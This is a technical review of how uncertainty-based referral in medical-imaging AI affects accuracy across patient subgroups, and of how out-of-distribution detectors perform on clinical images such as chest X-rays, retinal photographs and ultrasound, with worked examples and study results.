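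Group B's accuracy on the remaining cases falls because its bell curve peaks on the side of zero where diagnoses are wrong. The lower threshold removes 43% of its correct diagnoses but only 33% of its wrong ones. In Group A, the same threshold removes 10% of the correct diagnoses and 66% of the wrong ones.

Referral still reduces the number of unchecked errors in Group B, from 599 to 227. If clinicians read the referred cases correctly, the group as a whole is better off than with no referral. But the hospital may see an accuracy of 96% and trust the retained diagnoses, although about two-thirds of those in Group B are wrong. Relative inequality also grows. Without referral, an unchecked error is 9 times as common in Group B as in Group A. At the higher threshold, it is about 36 times as common.

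The turning point at 50% depends on two conditions. The distribution of margins must be symmetric, and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution must curve downwards below the mean. Jones and colleagues call this second property left-log-concavity, and bell curves have it. Under these conditions, accuracy never falls with more referral if it starts at 50% or above, and never rises if it starts below. Accuracy in a group that starts below 50% also keeps falling if the group's distribution is skewed towards confident errors.

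A group whose margins are skewed in this way can lose accuracy even if it starts above 50%. On two of the five datasets, including the chest X-rays, the worst group started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors. Its accuracy first rose and then fell, a pattern the theorem doesn't cover.

#### The trade-off between errors and referrals

Even when every group improves, the gap between them can widen. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each group with a reference that has the same total numbers of correct and wrong retained diagnoses, but chosen at random regardless of group. At a threshold of 0.5, Group B's accuracy is 36%, whereas it would be 54% under the reference. They prove that if the groups' margins have the same bell-like shape and differ only in position, referral cannot give the worst group higher accuracy than the reference does.

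To match the reference, the clinic must refer a larger share of the worst group than of other patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 30% of the worst group and 10% of other patients. Cases with margins near zero must then be at least three times as common in the worst group, so the clinic would at first refer patients from that group at three or more times the rate of others. Reducing the difference in error rates between groups may therefore increase the difference in their referral rates.

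### The chest X-ray experiment

For the medical test, Jones and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert images to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. They defined four groups by whether the patient had an effusion and whether the X-ray showed a support device such as a tube. To strengthen the false clue, they chose training images so that the effusion and the device were either both present or both absent in 90% of cases.

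Patients with an effusion but no device were the smallest group, with 5,467 of the 112,100 training images, and this group tended to have the lowest accuracy. These patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated, and every error in this group is a missed effusion. As more cases were referred, the group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell, but stayed well below the reference at every threshold. MC dropout helped the group even less than the ordinary confidence score. Because the researchers had strengthened the false clue, the experiment shows how the failure can happen but not how large it would be in an ordinary hospital.

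Groups that start below 50% occur in medical imaging, though overall accuracy can hide them. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy for groups defined by recorded information, such as race or X-ray view, ranged from 80% to 94%. But sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%, so in at least one group the model missed more than half of the diseased patients. If those patients' margins meet the two conditions, more referral will lower the model's sensitivity among those it retains. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to search for groups on which the model performed poorly and found a set of 738 skin lesions with an accuracy of 5%. Since 721 were negative, nearly all the errors were false alarms.

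#### Training for equal accuracy

Jones and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a network to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. The networks started with similar accuracy in every group, and referral then improved the worst group on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the reference. Small gaps remained on the chest X-rays. The method requires group labels for the training images. The researchers left the fairness of unequal referral rates to future work.

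Equal accuracy across patient groups before referral does not guarantee equal accuracy after it. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) compared skin-lesion diagnoses for patients under 60 with those for patients aged 60 or over. An ordinary network had a large accuracy gap between the two groups, but the gap shrank as they removed uncertain cases. Training on equal numbers from each age group narrowed the initial gap but lowered accuracy in both groups, and the gap then grew as they removed more cases. Group DRO gave mixed results, with the gap growing slightly for some rare diagnoses.

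These results fit the margin argument better than they first appear to, because the effect of referral depends on the whole distribution of margins in each group. Two groups can have the same accuracy but very different numbers of confident errors. Group DRO made the distributions similar in Jones and colleagues' experiments, although it doesn't train for this directly.

### Missed disease in one group, extra referrals in another

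The groups in the first example differed in how well the model read their images. Referral can also be unequal when the model separates diseased from healthy patients equally well in both groups but gives one group higher scores. Suppose Groups C and D each have 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease. In Group C, the logits average −2 for healthy patients and 1 for diseased ones. In Group D, both averages are one point higher. All the distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so both groups have an AUC of 0.98. The clinic refers everyone with a logit between −1 and 1.

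| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients referred | 1,416 | 4,295 |
| Diseased patients referred | 477 | 157 |
| False alarms among retained cases | 12 | 205 |
| Missed disease among retained cases | 23 | 1 |

More disease is missed in Group C, while patients in Group D face more waiting, repeat examinations and unnecessary follow-up. Averaging over the two groups or comparing their AUCs would hide both problems.

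Chest X-ray models often show this kind of difference. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models at two American hospitals. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups within either hospital. But at a shared threshold, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates was 12 percentage points at one hospital and 6 at the other. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. The researchers didn't test referral, but a referral band around a shared threshold would probably affect these groups unequally.

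Poor image quality can also lead to extra referrals. *Retinograd-AI*, a study of patients with inherited retinal diseases, used software to judge whether images were good enough to grade. The share of gradable images was 80.2% for White patients, 67.7% for Asian and mixed patients, and 39% for children under 15. If a clinic repeated or referred every ungradable image, it would do so about 1.6 times as often for Asian and mixed patients as for White patients.

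*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of AI in diabetic eye screening, describes an Australian study in which a model trained on images from a Chinese population had lower specificity for Aboriginal patients than for others. However, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports equitable performance across population groups in an English screening service.

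#### Race and scanner type in mammography

In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) tested referral with an MC dropout network that rated breast density. They measured its agreement with radiologists using kappa, which corrects for chance. As they raised the share of cases excluded for high predictive entropy from 1% to 25%, overall kappa rose from 0.646 to 0.682, but the average difference in kappa between race groups also rose, from 0.040 to 0.056. Average uncertainty was similar across race groups, so the gap can widen even when groups are probably referred at similar rates.

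The choice of uncertainty score mattered more for scanners. Agreement was worst on the rarest scanner types, with a kappa of 0.551. Images from these scanners had the lowest average uncertainty when the score was based on the highest averaged probability, but the highest when it was the variance of the sampled predictions. A clinic using the first score would therefore tend to retain these images rather than refer them to experts. At 25% exclusion, the average difference between scanner types grew from 0.064 to 0.082 with the first score but fell from 0.061 to 0.040 with the second.

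### Fairness in cooperation between AI and clinicians

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the referral rule. Its system, PecMan, has a shared network with a separate last layer for each patient group. For each image, a second network selects one or more of these layers, the clinician's diagnosis, or both, and a third network produces the final diagnosis. PecMan needs patients' group labels only during training. Of the skin images it sent to only one sex's layer, about 30% went to the layer for the opposite sex, but this did little harm because each layer also worked adequately on the other sex.

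The researchers scored the systems with a version of AUC that falls when groups differ in performance, averaged over all referral rates. PecMan scored between 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points higher than LECODU, a cooperative system without a fairness objective, on four collections of skin images, mammograms and chest X-rays. But the clinicians were simulated, with random errors that didn't depend on how hard the image was. Real clinicians may make more errors on the images the model refers. A single score also can't show whether a group's disadvantage comes from missed disease or from extra referrals.

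The table shows which groups these studies compared. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two-way splits don't capture combinations, such as older women from an ethnic minority.

| Study | Images | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Effusion or not, with or without a support device |
| Lu and colleagues | Mammograms | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other; four scanner categories |
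| Mehta and colleagues | Skin lesions | Under 60 or older; sex |
| Mehta and colleagues | Brain scans | Large or small tumours; imaging centre; under 70 or older |
| Zhang and colleagues | Skin lesions | Sex |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mammograms | Up to 55 or older |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Sex; White or non-White |

### What to report for each group

A referral study should give the following for each group, at the threshold a clinic would actually use:

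- the number of patients and how many have the disease
- the referral rates for diseased and healthy patients
- the number of missed cases and false alarms among retained patients, with and without referral
- the waiting times, repeat images and unnecessary follow-up after referral

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, summarise the second item usefully by subtracting the lowest share of cases retained in any group from the share retained overall. In their tests on everyday images, a different confidence score cut this gap from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6 on photographs of birds, but raised the worst group's error rate by 5–7 points on another collection. Adding random noise to a score also narrows the gap, because referral then depends less on the group, but it makes referral worse at catching errors. Studies therefore need to report both the gap and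 the error rates.

All of these figures are less reliable for small groups, and referral makes the groups smaller. Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error rate if the model retains fewer than 25 of the group's images. Even with 25 diagnoses, two errors give a rate of 8% with a 95% interval, by the method they use, of 2% to 25%. With 20 errors in 250 diagnoses, the rate is the same but the interval is 5% to 12%. The precision of a missed-disease rate depends on the number of diseased patients in the group, which is usually much lower than the group's total. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* gives no results by race for macular degeneration because Black patients made up less than 3.7% of the data. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* compares race and sex groups in test sets of only 89 and 84 cases.

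Chance alone also produces a gap between the best and worst groups. At one hospital in Lotfinia and colleagues' study, the median difference in AUC between race groups was 0.060, but they would expect 0.046 even if the model worked equally well for every group. Their test would typically have detected only differences above about 0.08, so the lack of a significant result doesn't prove that the model performed equally well across groups. Treating several images of one patient as independent underestimates the differences expected by chance, by a factor of about two for false positive rates.

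Pooling data from several hospitals gives larger patient groups but can confuse differences between those groups with differences between hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the test patients from two hospitals, the median gap in false alarms between race groups was 21 per 100 X-rays, compared with 12 at one hospital and 6 at the other. A study that pools its data should therefore also compare the groups within each hospital.

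## Detecting images unlike the training data

A referral score measures uncertainty about a diagnosis, but for some images none of the model's possible diagnoses can be right. If a retinal model labels a chest X-ray "healthy" with a probability of 0.99, referral based on uncertainty will not send the image to an expert. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, lists chest X-rays, slit-lamp views and photographs of the outside of the eye among the images that can enter a retinal clinic's system by mistake. A separate check before the diagnosis can reject such images however confident the model is.

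### Far cases, near cases and misdiagnoses

Out-of-distribution images can differ from the training images a lot or a little. A chest X-ray sent to a retinal model is a far case because it shows a different organ and uses a different imaging technique. A retinal image showing a disease absent from training is a near case because it comes from the same kind of camera and most of it resembles the training images. A photograph from a new scanner is also close to the training images, but its correct diagnosis is still among the model's options.

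Researchers set these boundaries differently. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) put most changes of scanner in a separate group because the diagnoses still apply. But for a model trained on brain MRI scans, they count CT scans of the same patients as near foreign images. Brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, so they don't expect the model to stay reliable.

Whether an image is foreign and whether the model will misdiagnose it are separate matters:

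| | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | A clear photograph of a healthy retina | A grade 2 retina that the model calls grade 1 |
| Foreign image | A sharp photograph from a new camera | A retina with a tumour that the model calls healthy |

A detector should flag both images in the bottom row, while a referral score should flag both in the right-hand column. A detector that flagged every photograph from a new camera would be working correctly, but if the model reads those photographs well, there would be no benefit in referring them to ophthalmologists.

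### The main scores

Detectors differ mostly in which part of the computation they use.

| Score | Input | Sign of a foreign image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The model's final probabilities | Low value |
| Mutual information | Probabilities from several sampled networks | High value |
| Energy | The logits, before they become probabilities | High value |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features from the layer before the last | High value |
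| Likelihood | The image and a separate generative model | Low value |
| Diffusion trajectory | The image and a separate diffusion model | Value that is rare among ordinary images |

The maximum softmax probability, maxₖ p(y = k | x), is the softmax score used as the baseline in the comparisons of referral scores. With two diagnoses, it ranks images in the same order of uncertainty as entropy, so a clinic that uses it as a detector is reusing its referral score. Mutual information, the epistemic part of predictive entropy, is high only if the sampled networks disagree.

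Energy needs a network with a separate logit fₖ for each diagnosis:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

An image with logits of 12 and 10 and another with logits of 2 and 0 both get a softmax probability of 0.88 for the top class, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Energy also depends on their size. The energies are −12.1 and −2.1, and the second image looks less like the training data because none of its logits is large.

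The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features h(x) lie from the average features μₖ of the nearest class:

D(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the features of the training images vary. A deviation from the average adds more to the distance in directions where these images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 3 units from the average in the first feature gets a distance of 9/4 = 2.25, while one 3 units away in the second gets 9/0.25 = 36. A related score, ViM, measures how much of an image's features lies in these low-variance directions and combines this with the energy.

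Generative detectors use a separate model of what ordinary images look like. Some calculate the likelihood p(x) of the new image, and others try to reconstruct the image and measure the error. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, avoid both steps. Their diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy image. The method adds noise to a new image in five steps, records the network's estimate εₜ at each step, and calculates

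s(x) = ‖Σₜ εₜ‖ᵖ + ‖Σₜ ∂εₜ/∂t‖ᵖ

with p = 3. The first term adds up the estimates and the second adds up how they change from one step to the next. The method then checks how common the resulting value is among ordinary validation images and flags the image if it is rare. This takes 55 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, compared with 940 for a diffusion method that reconstructs the image.

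A detector might do better if it could compare each new image directly with the training images, but developers often can't send those to hospitals. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a new network for each image. The network learns to distinguish that image from the training set, and the score is the number of training rounds this takes. An image unlike the training data should need few rounds because it is easy to distinguish. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's weights. The method compared favourably with existing detectors on 12 tasks with skin, breast, chest and tissue images, but it needs a training run and a connection to the developer for every patient.

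### Detection measures and false alarms in a clinic

The detection AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen foreign image as more foreign than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means the detector tends to score foreign images as less foreign than ordinary ones.

A clinic's workload depends on how rare foreign images are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. A more practical measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of foreign ones. If 1 image in 200 is foreign, a set of 10,000 contains 50 foreign images and 9,950 ordinary ones, and the detector catches about 48 of the 50.

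| False positive rate at 95% detection | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,975 | 1% |
| 20% | 1,990 | 2% |
| 5% | 498 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 32% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be below 0.5%.

Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, and report the share of foreign images that it also accepts. Gutbrod and colleagues' definition could mean either. They report an average of 49% for ViM on near foreign images. If the threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign images, the clinic would find 48 of its 50 foreign images, with about 4,850 false alarms. If it is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the clinic would find about 26 of the 50, with about 500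 false alarms.

### Far images can be easy to catch

The VUNO study tested whether a filter for retinal photographs needs deep learning. The simpler of its two filters calculates 39 features of each image, such as how circular the bright area is, whether the corners are dark and how smooth the texture is. A set of decision trees then classifies the image as a colour photograph of the retina or something else. The other filter was ResNet-18, a small deep network. The researchers used 61,143 images, including X-rays, brain scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and other kinds of retinal image.

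Both versions reached an AUROC of 1.000. At its lowest resolution, the simple version took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, about a sixth of the deep network's time, and was 99.9% accurate on the external test set.

The 99.9% accuracy is less informative than it seems, because only 597 of the 15,234 external images were retinal photographs. It means about 15 errors. If all 15 were retinal photographs that the filter wrongly rejected, its false alarm rate would be 2.5%, or about 250 false alarms in the clinic above. The near-perfect AUROC suggests that a better threshold could avoid most of them. The test was also easier than clinical use would be, since the filter was trained on foreign images and two of the external sources were also listed as training sources. Still, a clinic can predict most of its far cases, and round retinas on a dark background are easy to recognise.

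### OpenMIBOOD and the near cases

Near foreign images are much harder to detect than far ones. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three trained networks, using 14 datasets. The first network recognises dividing cells in tumour tissue, the second instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from normal scans. The table gives the detection AUROC in percent for near and far foreign images.

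| Score | Cells: near | Cells: far | Surgery: near | Surgery: far | Brain: near | Brain: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, layer before the last | 63.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9 | 80.9 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 53.5 | 78.5 |
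| MC dropout | 55.8 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 77.1 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 84.5 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 69.7 |

Averaged over the near cases, the softmax probability reached 53.2%, MC dropout 53.0% and energy 48.8%, so none was much use. Feature-based scores did far better, with 78.6% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 80.7% for ViM.

The network for surgery videos was sometimes more confident about images unlike its training data than about ordinary frames, so high confidence can mislead. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average probability was 79% in ordinary frames and 94% in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which contain different instruments. It was also more confident in "no instrument" for photographs of bowel polyps, which are far from the training data, than for ordinary frames. That answer may often be correct for the polyp photographs, which is one reason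 an uncertainty score wouldn't flag them.

The Mahalanobis distance over all layers has by far the best results, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that they may be misleading. The method includes the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it detects a new scanner or stain very well. It did much worse on images of a new type of cell from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images. An unseen disease photographed with the clinic's usual camera is more like this second case. The method also learns how much weight to give each layer from examples of foreign images, and the researchers tuned the detectors on validation images from the same near collections they later tested them on. A hospital can't train or tune a detector this way for a disease nobody has anticipated.

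The ranking also differs from the one for everyday photographs, where scores based on probabilities or logits tend to perform best. A detector's record on everyday photographs is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a hospital. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because medical images vary less and medical models usually have few classes, which could keep the features of images like the training data closer together.

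### Held-out diseases in MedMNIST

Abdi and colleagues instead took their near foreign images from classes they had left out of training. They did this for each of five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images, and for a separate collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays. Images from the other collections were the far cases.

The diffusion detector had an average AUROC of 83.3% on near cases and 93.7% on far ones. On the four collections without chest X-rays, it averaged 80.9% and 97.8%, compared with 57.5% and 85.3% for G-ODIN, which adjusts a classifier's confidence. An earlier energy-based model, trained partly on synthetic foreign images, had 79.8% and 97.9%, so the diffusion detector's advantage over its strongest competitor is small.

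The averages also hide large differences. For kidney tissue, the diffusion detector recognised images from other collections almost perfectly (99.9%) but did poorly on tissue types left out of training (64.6%). In dermatology, where unseen skin diseases have been used as a test since at least 2020, it scored 77.3% on skin conditions left out of training and 99.1% on images that didn't show skin lesions.

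The worst results came from the likelihood of a normalizing flow, a generative model that can calculate p(x) exactly. It averaged 35.4% on far cases and 9.0% on one X-ray collection, which means the model nearly always gave foreign images in that collection a higher likelihood than ordinary ones.

More training data didn't always help. For blood cells, the near AUROC was 0.886 when the diffusion model trained on blood cells and 0.896 when it trained on a larger collection of colon tissue. It fell to 0.775 when the model trained on all the colour collections together, and to 0.597 when it trained on everyday photographs. A hospital might therefore be able to use a ready-made detector, but only one trained on a suitable kind of medical image.

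### Fetal ultrasound: good detection, worse referral

All the classifier-based detectors above use the network that makes the diagnosis. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, asked whether a network trained for a different task would be better at detecting images unlike the training data. They trained networks for four tasks on the same fetal ultrasound images: identifying the part of the body (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest), the scanner model, the type of image file and the mother's weight group. They combined each task with eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds, for a total of 160 networks.

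The best training task for detection depended on the type of shift. The scanner networks were best at detecting images from another hospital and lower-quality images from African clinics, with almost every uncertainty method. The networks that identify the body part were by far the best at detecting views of other body parts from the original source. For other body parts from the second hospital, the scanner networks were again the best, but only slightly, probably because some of those images came from different probes.

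The researchers then used the same scores for referral. They withheld the body-part classifications with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all thresholds. The scanner networks generally did worse than the body-part networks, even on the images from new sources that they had detected so well. An unfamiliar scanner doesn't make every image hard to classify, so using a score that reacts to the scanner means referring many images that the model would have classified correctly. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score by its detection results if the aim is to notice a change in the incoming images, and by its referral results if it is to divide cases between the model and a clinician.

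### RETINA's detection results

The appendix to the RETINA benchmark shows the same conflict. Band and colleagues measured how well predictive entropy separates shifted photographs from in-domain ones. The last column repeats each method's accuracy on severe disease when no cases are referred.

| Method | Detection AUROC: Indian photographs | Detection AUROC: severe disease | Severe cases diagnosed correctly |
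|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 37.6% | 44.0% | 74.4% |
| MC dropout | 37.6% | 34.9% | 86.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 41.7% | 56.8% | 74.5% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 52.4% | 60.4% | 73.5% |
| Radial ensemble | 36.5% | 79.7% | 54.4% |

No method scored above 52.4% on the Indian photographs, and most scored well below 50%, so the networks tended to be more certain about these photographs than about the American ones. A clinic could not have used the networks' entropy to detect the change of camera.

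On severe disease, the radial ensemble was the best detector in the benchmark, but it missed nearly half of the patients. MC dropout was the worst detector because it was usually confident, and usually right, that a severely damaged retina was diseased. A hospital that chose its model by detection AUROC would pick the most dangerous one for these patients. High uncertainty on unfamiliar images is useful only if the model is likely to misread them.

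Band and colleagues used total uncertainty and didn't test mutual information, so these figures don't show whether epistemic uncertainty would work better. In the lung and throat scans that Christensen's group studied, epistemic uncertainty was usually the better of the two at identifying unfamiliar images.

### Whether Bayesian uncertainty should detect foreign images

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that Bayes' theorem does not imply that a more exact posterior will better detect images unlike the training data. Papers that introduce a new Bayesian method often include a test on such images, as if better detection would follow from a more exact posterior.

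Their thought experiment has only two possible functions, g and h, which give different predictions for every input. If g is correct and the training data rule out h, no disagreement remains for any input. The epistemic uncertainty is then as low for a chest X-ray as for a retinal photograph. Even though the inference is perfect, the uncertainty doesn't depend on whether an input resembles the training data.

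Epistemic uncertainty works as a detector only if the prior allows many functions that agree on the training images and disagree elsewhere. Some priors do, such as a Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, where the similarity k of two inputs falls with the distance d between them, for example as k = exp(−d²/2). With one noise-free training point, the variance of the prediction is 1 − k², which is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3. With more data, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training points cover the region around the input, so it is higher for images unlike the training data.

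Ordinary networks don't have this property. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate its uncertainty exactly. For networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, the uncertainty varied between inputs even before training, and the kernel didn't behave like a measure of distance, so low uncertainty did not reliably mark the regions that contained training data. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved similarly. Poor approximations therefore can't be the only reason Bayesian networks miss foreign images.

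Networks can be made to behave more like the RBF kernel, for example by using cosine units. But the demonstrations use problems with only one or two inputs. Estimates of data density get much worse with many inputs, so these demonstrations are weak evidence that the approach would work on images with thousands of pixels.

A prior that helps a model generalize may also make the model worse at detecting unfamiliar data. On data that repeat in a regular cycle, a periodic prior had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. It was also confident far outside the training range, because it extended the cycle there. Similarly, a retinal model that works well with new cameras would be justifiably confident about their photographs, so its uncertainty would be a poor way to detect new cameras.

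### The objection to features, uncertainty and likelihood

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to nearly all detectors in common use. They argue that these detectors measure something that only sometimes coincides with an image being unlike the training data, and that better scores or larger models can't fully fix this.

Feature distances fail when the training task does not require the network to learn the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. SNGP is meant to prevent this problem, known as feature collapse.

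Researchers trained a classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images to measure how much detection error is unavoidable. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the foreign images in advance. Even so, with the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on foreign images that resembled the training data. Ordinary detectors did worse because they had no way to identify the useful features, and the best features for detecting one kind of foreign image were often poor for another.

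Uncertainty scores do not separate doubt about the diagnosis from doubt about where the image comes from. Ordinary photographs that showed several objects had high uncertainty, even though they came from the same source as the training images. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes, had about the same uncertainty as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images unlike the training data.

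Epistemic uncertainty can also fail to reveal that an image is unlike the training data. As the training set grows, the posterior concentrates on a few very similar networks, and their disagreement shrinks for all images. With unlimited data, it would disappear even for foreign images. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to that of a single network. A hospital that collected more retinal photographs could therefore improve its diagnoses but become worse at detecting foreign images.

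Generative models are an alternative that estimates p(x) directly, but p(x) describes only how probable an image is among ordinary images. Whether an image is foreign also depends on how probable it is among foreign ones. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary images and on 2 for foreign ones. A perfect model of the ordinary images ranks a value of −1.5 as more unusual than a value of 1, although foreign images are much more likely to produce a 1. Its detection AUROC is 0.86. Ranking images by the measurement itself gives 0.92, but nobody could know that high values are the suspicious ones without having seen foreign images.

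### How much of the objection applies in a clinic

Li and colleagues did not test medical images, and their argument doesn't imply that detectors always fail. On the brain scans in OpenMIBOOD, the Mahalanobis distance reached 96% even for near cases. Their argument is a reason not to assume the same result on other datasets, and the 63% on tumour cells fits it well.

They also accept that adding an "anything else" class can work if the images used to train that class resemble the unfamiliar images the network receives in use. In their test, a network trained on cups as an example of "anything else" also rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters. A retinal clinic can collect examples of most images that staff might upload by mistake, but not of every rare eye disease.

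The mismatch matters less for referral than for detection, because a clinic mostly wants to know whether the diagnosis will be wrong, and uncertainty about the diagnosis is a reasonable way to estimate that. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on everyday images. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at catching misclassified images that resembled the training data. The best scores for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the type of network and on how different the images were.

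These changes were partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of how a network's features cluster by class to predict a shortlist of suitable scores for networks of a different design, without any foreign images. The average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best possible result was 55–80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. But a hospital would still have to pick one score from the shortlist, and it couldn't tell which was best without testing them on some foreign images.

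### Combining a detector with the referral score

The simplest arrangement is to filter images before they reach the model. Images that aren't retinal photographs, such as chest X-rays, go back to the person who uploaded them, because an ophthalmologist can't use them. The model diagnoses the rest, and the referral rule applies only to those, so the clinic should set its referral threshold on images that have passed the filter. A related question for screening programmes is how to handle retinal photographs that are too poor to grade.

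Training the filter as a separate model is safer. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, training the classifier itself to be uncertain about images unlike its training data improved detection in most tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of ordinary images. In a hospital, the lower accuracy could lead to more wrong diagnoses after a change of camera.

For images that differ only slightly from the training data, a clinic can refer an image if either the detector's score or the referral score exceeds its limit. If the detector flags 2% of ordinary images and the referral score independently flags 20%, the clinic refers 21.6% of ordinary images. Keeping the scores separate also lets the ophthalmologist know whether to look for an unusual disease or judge a borderline case.

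Adding the two scores is less reliable. When Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score, the sum outperformed both for some networks and images but had no clear advantage for others. A poor score can also make the sum worse. In the surgery videos, a score based only on low-variance features performed well on frames with moderate smoke. ViM, which adds energy to that score, did much worse because energy alone had an AUROC of 24% on those frames.

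Checking the images a detector flags leaves clinicians less time for those chosen by the referral score. In the clinic with 50 foreign images in 10,000, suppose a detector finds 26 of them and raises 498 false alarms. If the model misreads 10% of ordinary images, about 50 of the false alarms would be images it had misdiagnosed, so the 524 referrals would catch about 76 problems. If 30% of the model's 524 most uncertain diagnoses are wrong, referring those instead would catch 157. The detector is the better choice here only if missing a foreign image does much more harm than missing an ordinary error, as missing a tumour might.

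None of these studies measured how many wrong diagnoses remain when a filter, a detector for near cases and a referral score are used together. Such a test should count any diagnosis of a foreign image as an error if none of the model's options is correct, but count a photograph from a new camera as an error only if the model's diagnosis is wrong.

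## Allowing for the clinician's errors

A referral curve covers only the diagnoses that the model keeps. Studies that also give a figure for all patients often assume that clinicians diagnose every referred case correctly, as Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, do for their overall score. Without that assumption, the accuracy for all patients is

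system accuracy = (1 − r) × model's accuracy on retained cases + r × clinicians' accuracy on referred cases

where r is the referral rate.

In an earlier example, a model misread 100 of 1,000 photographs, and 60 of these errors were among the 200 most uncertain photographs. Suppose that the next 200 contain 20 errors and the remaining 600 contain the other 20. Without referral, the accuracy is 90%. The table shows how this accuracy changes with the referral rate and the clinicians' accuracy.

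| Clinicians' accuracy on referred cases | 20% referred | 40% referred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 98% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 75% | 91% | 88% |

Accuracy on the retained cases rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97%, regardless of how well the clinicians read the referred cases. A referral curve would therefore make the higher referral rate look better even in the last row, where it makes the whole system worse than the model alone. The model correctly classifies about 70% of the first 200 photographs referred and 90% of the next 200, so referring each group helps only if the clinicians do better than the model on that group.

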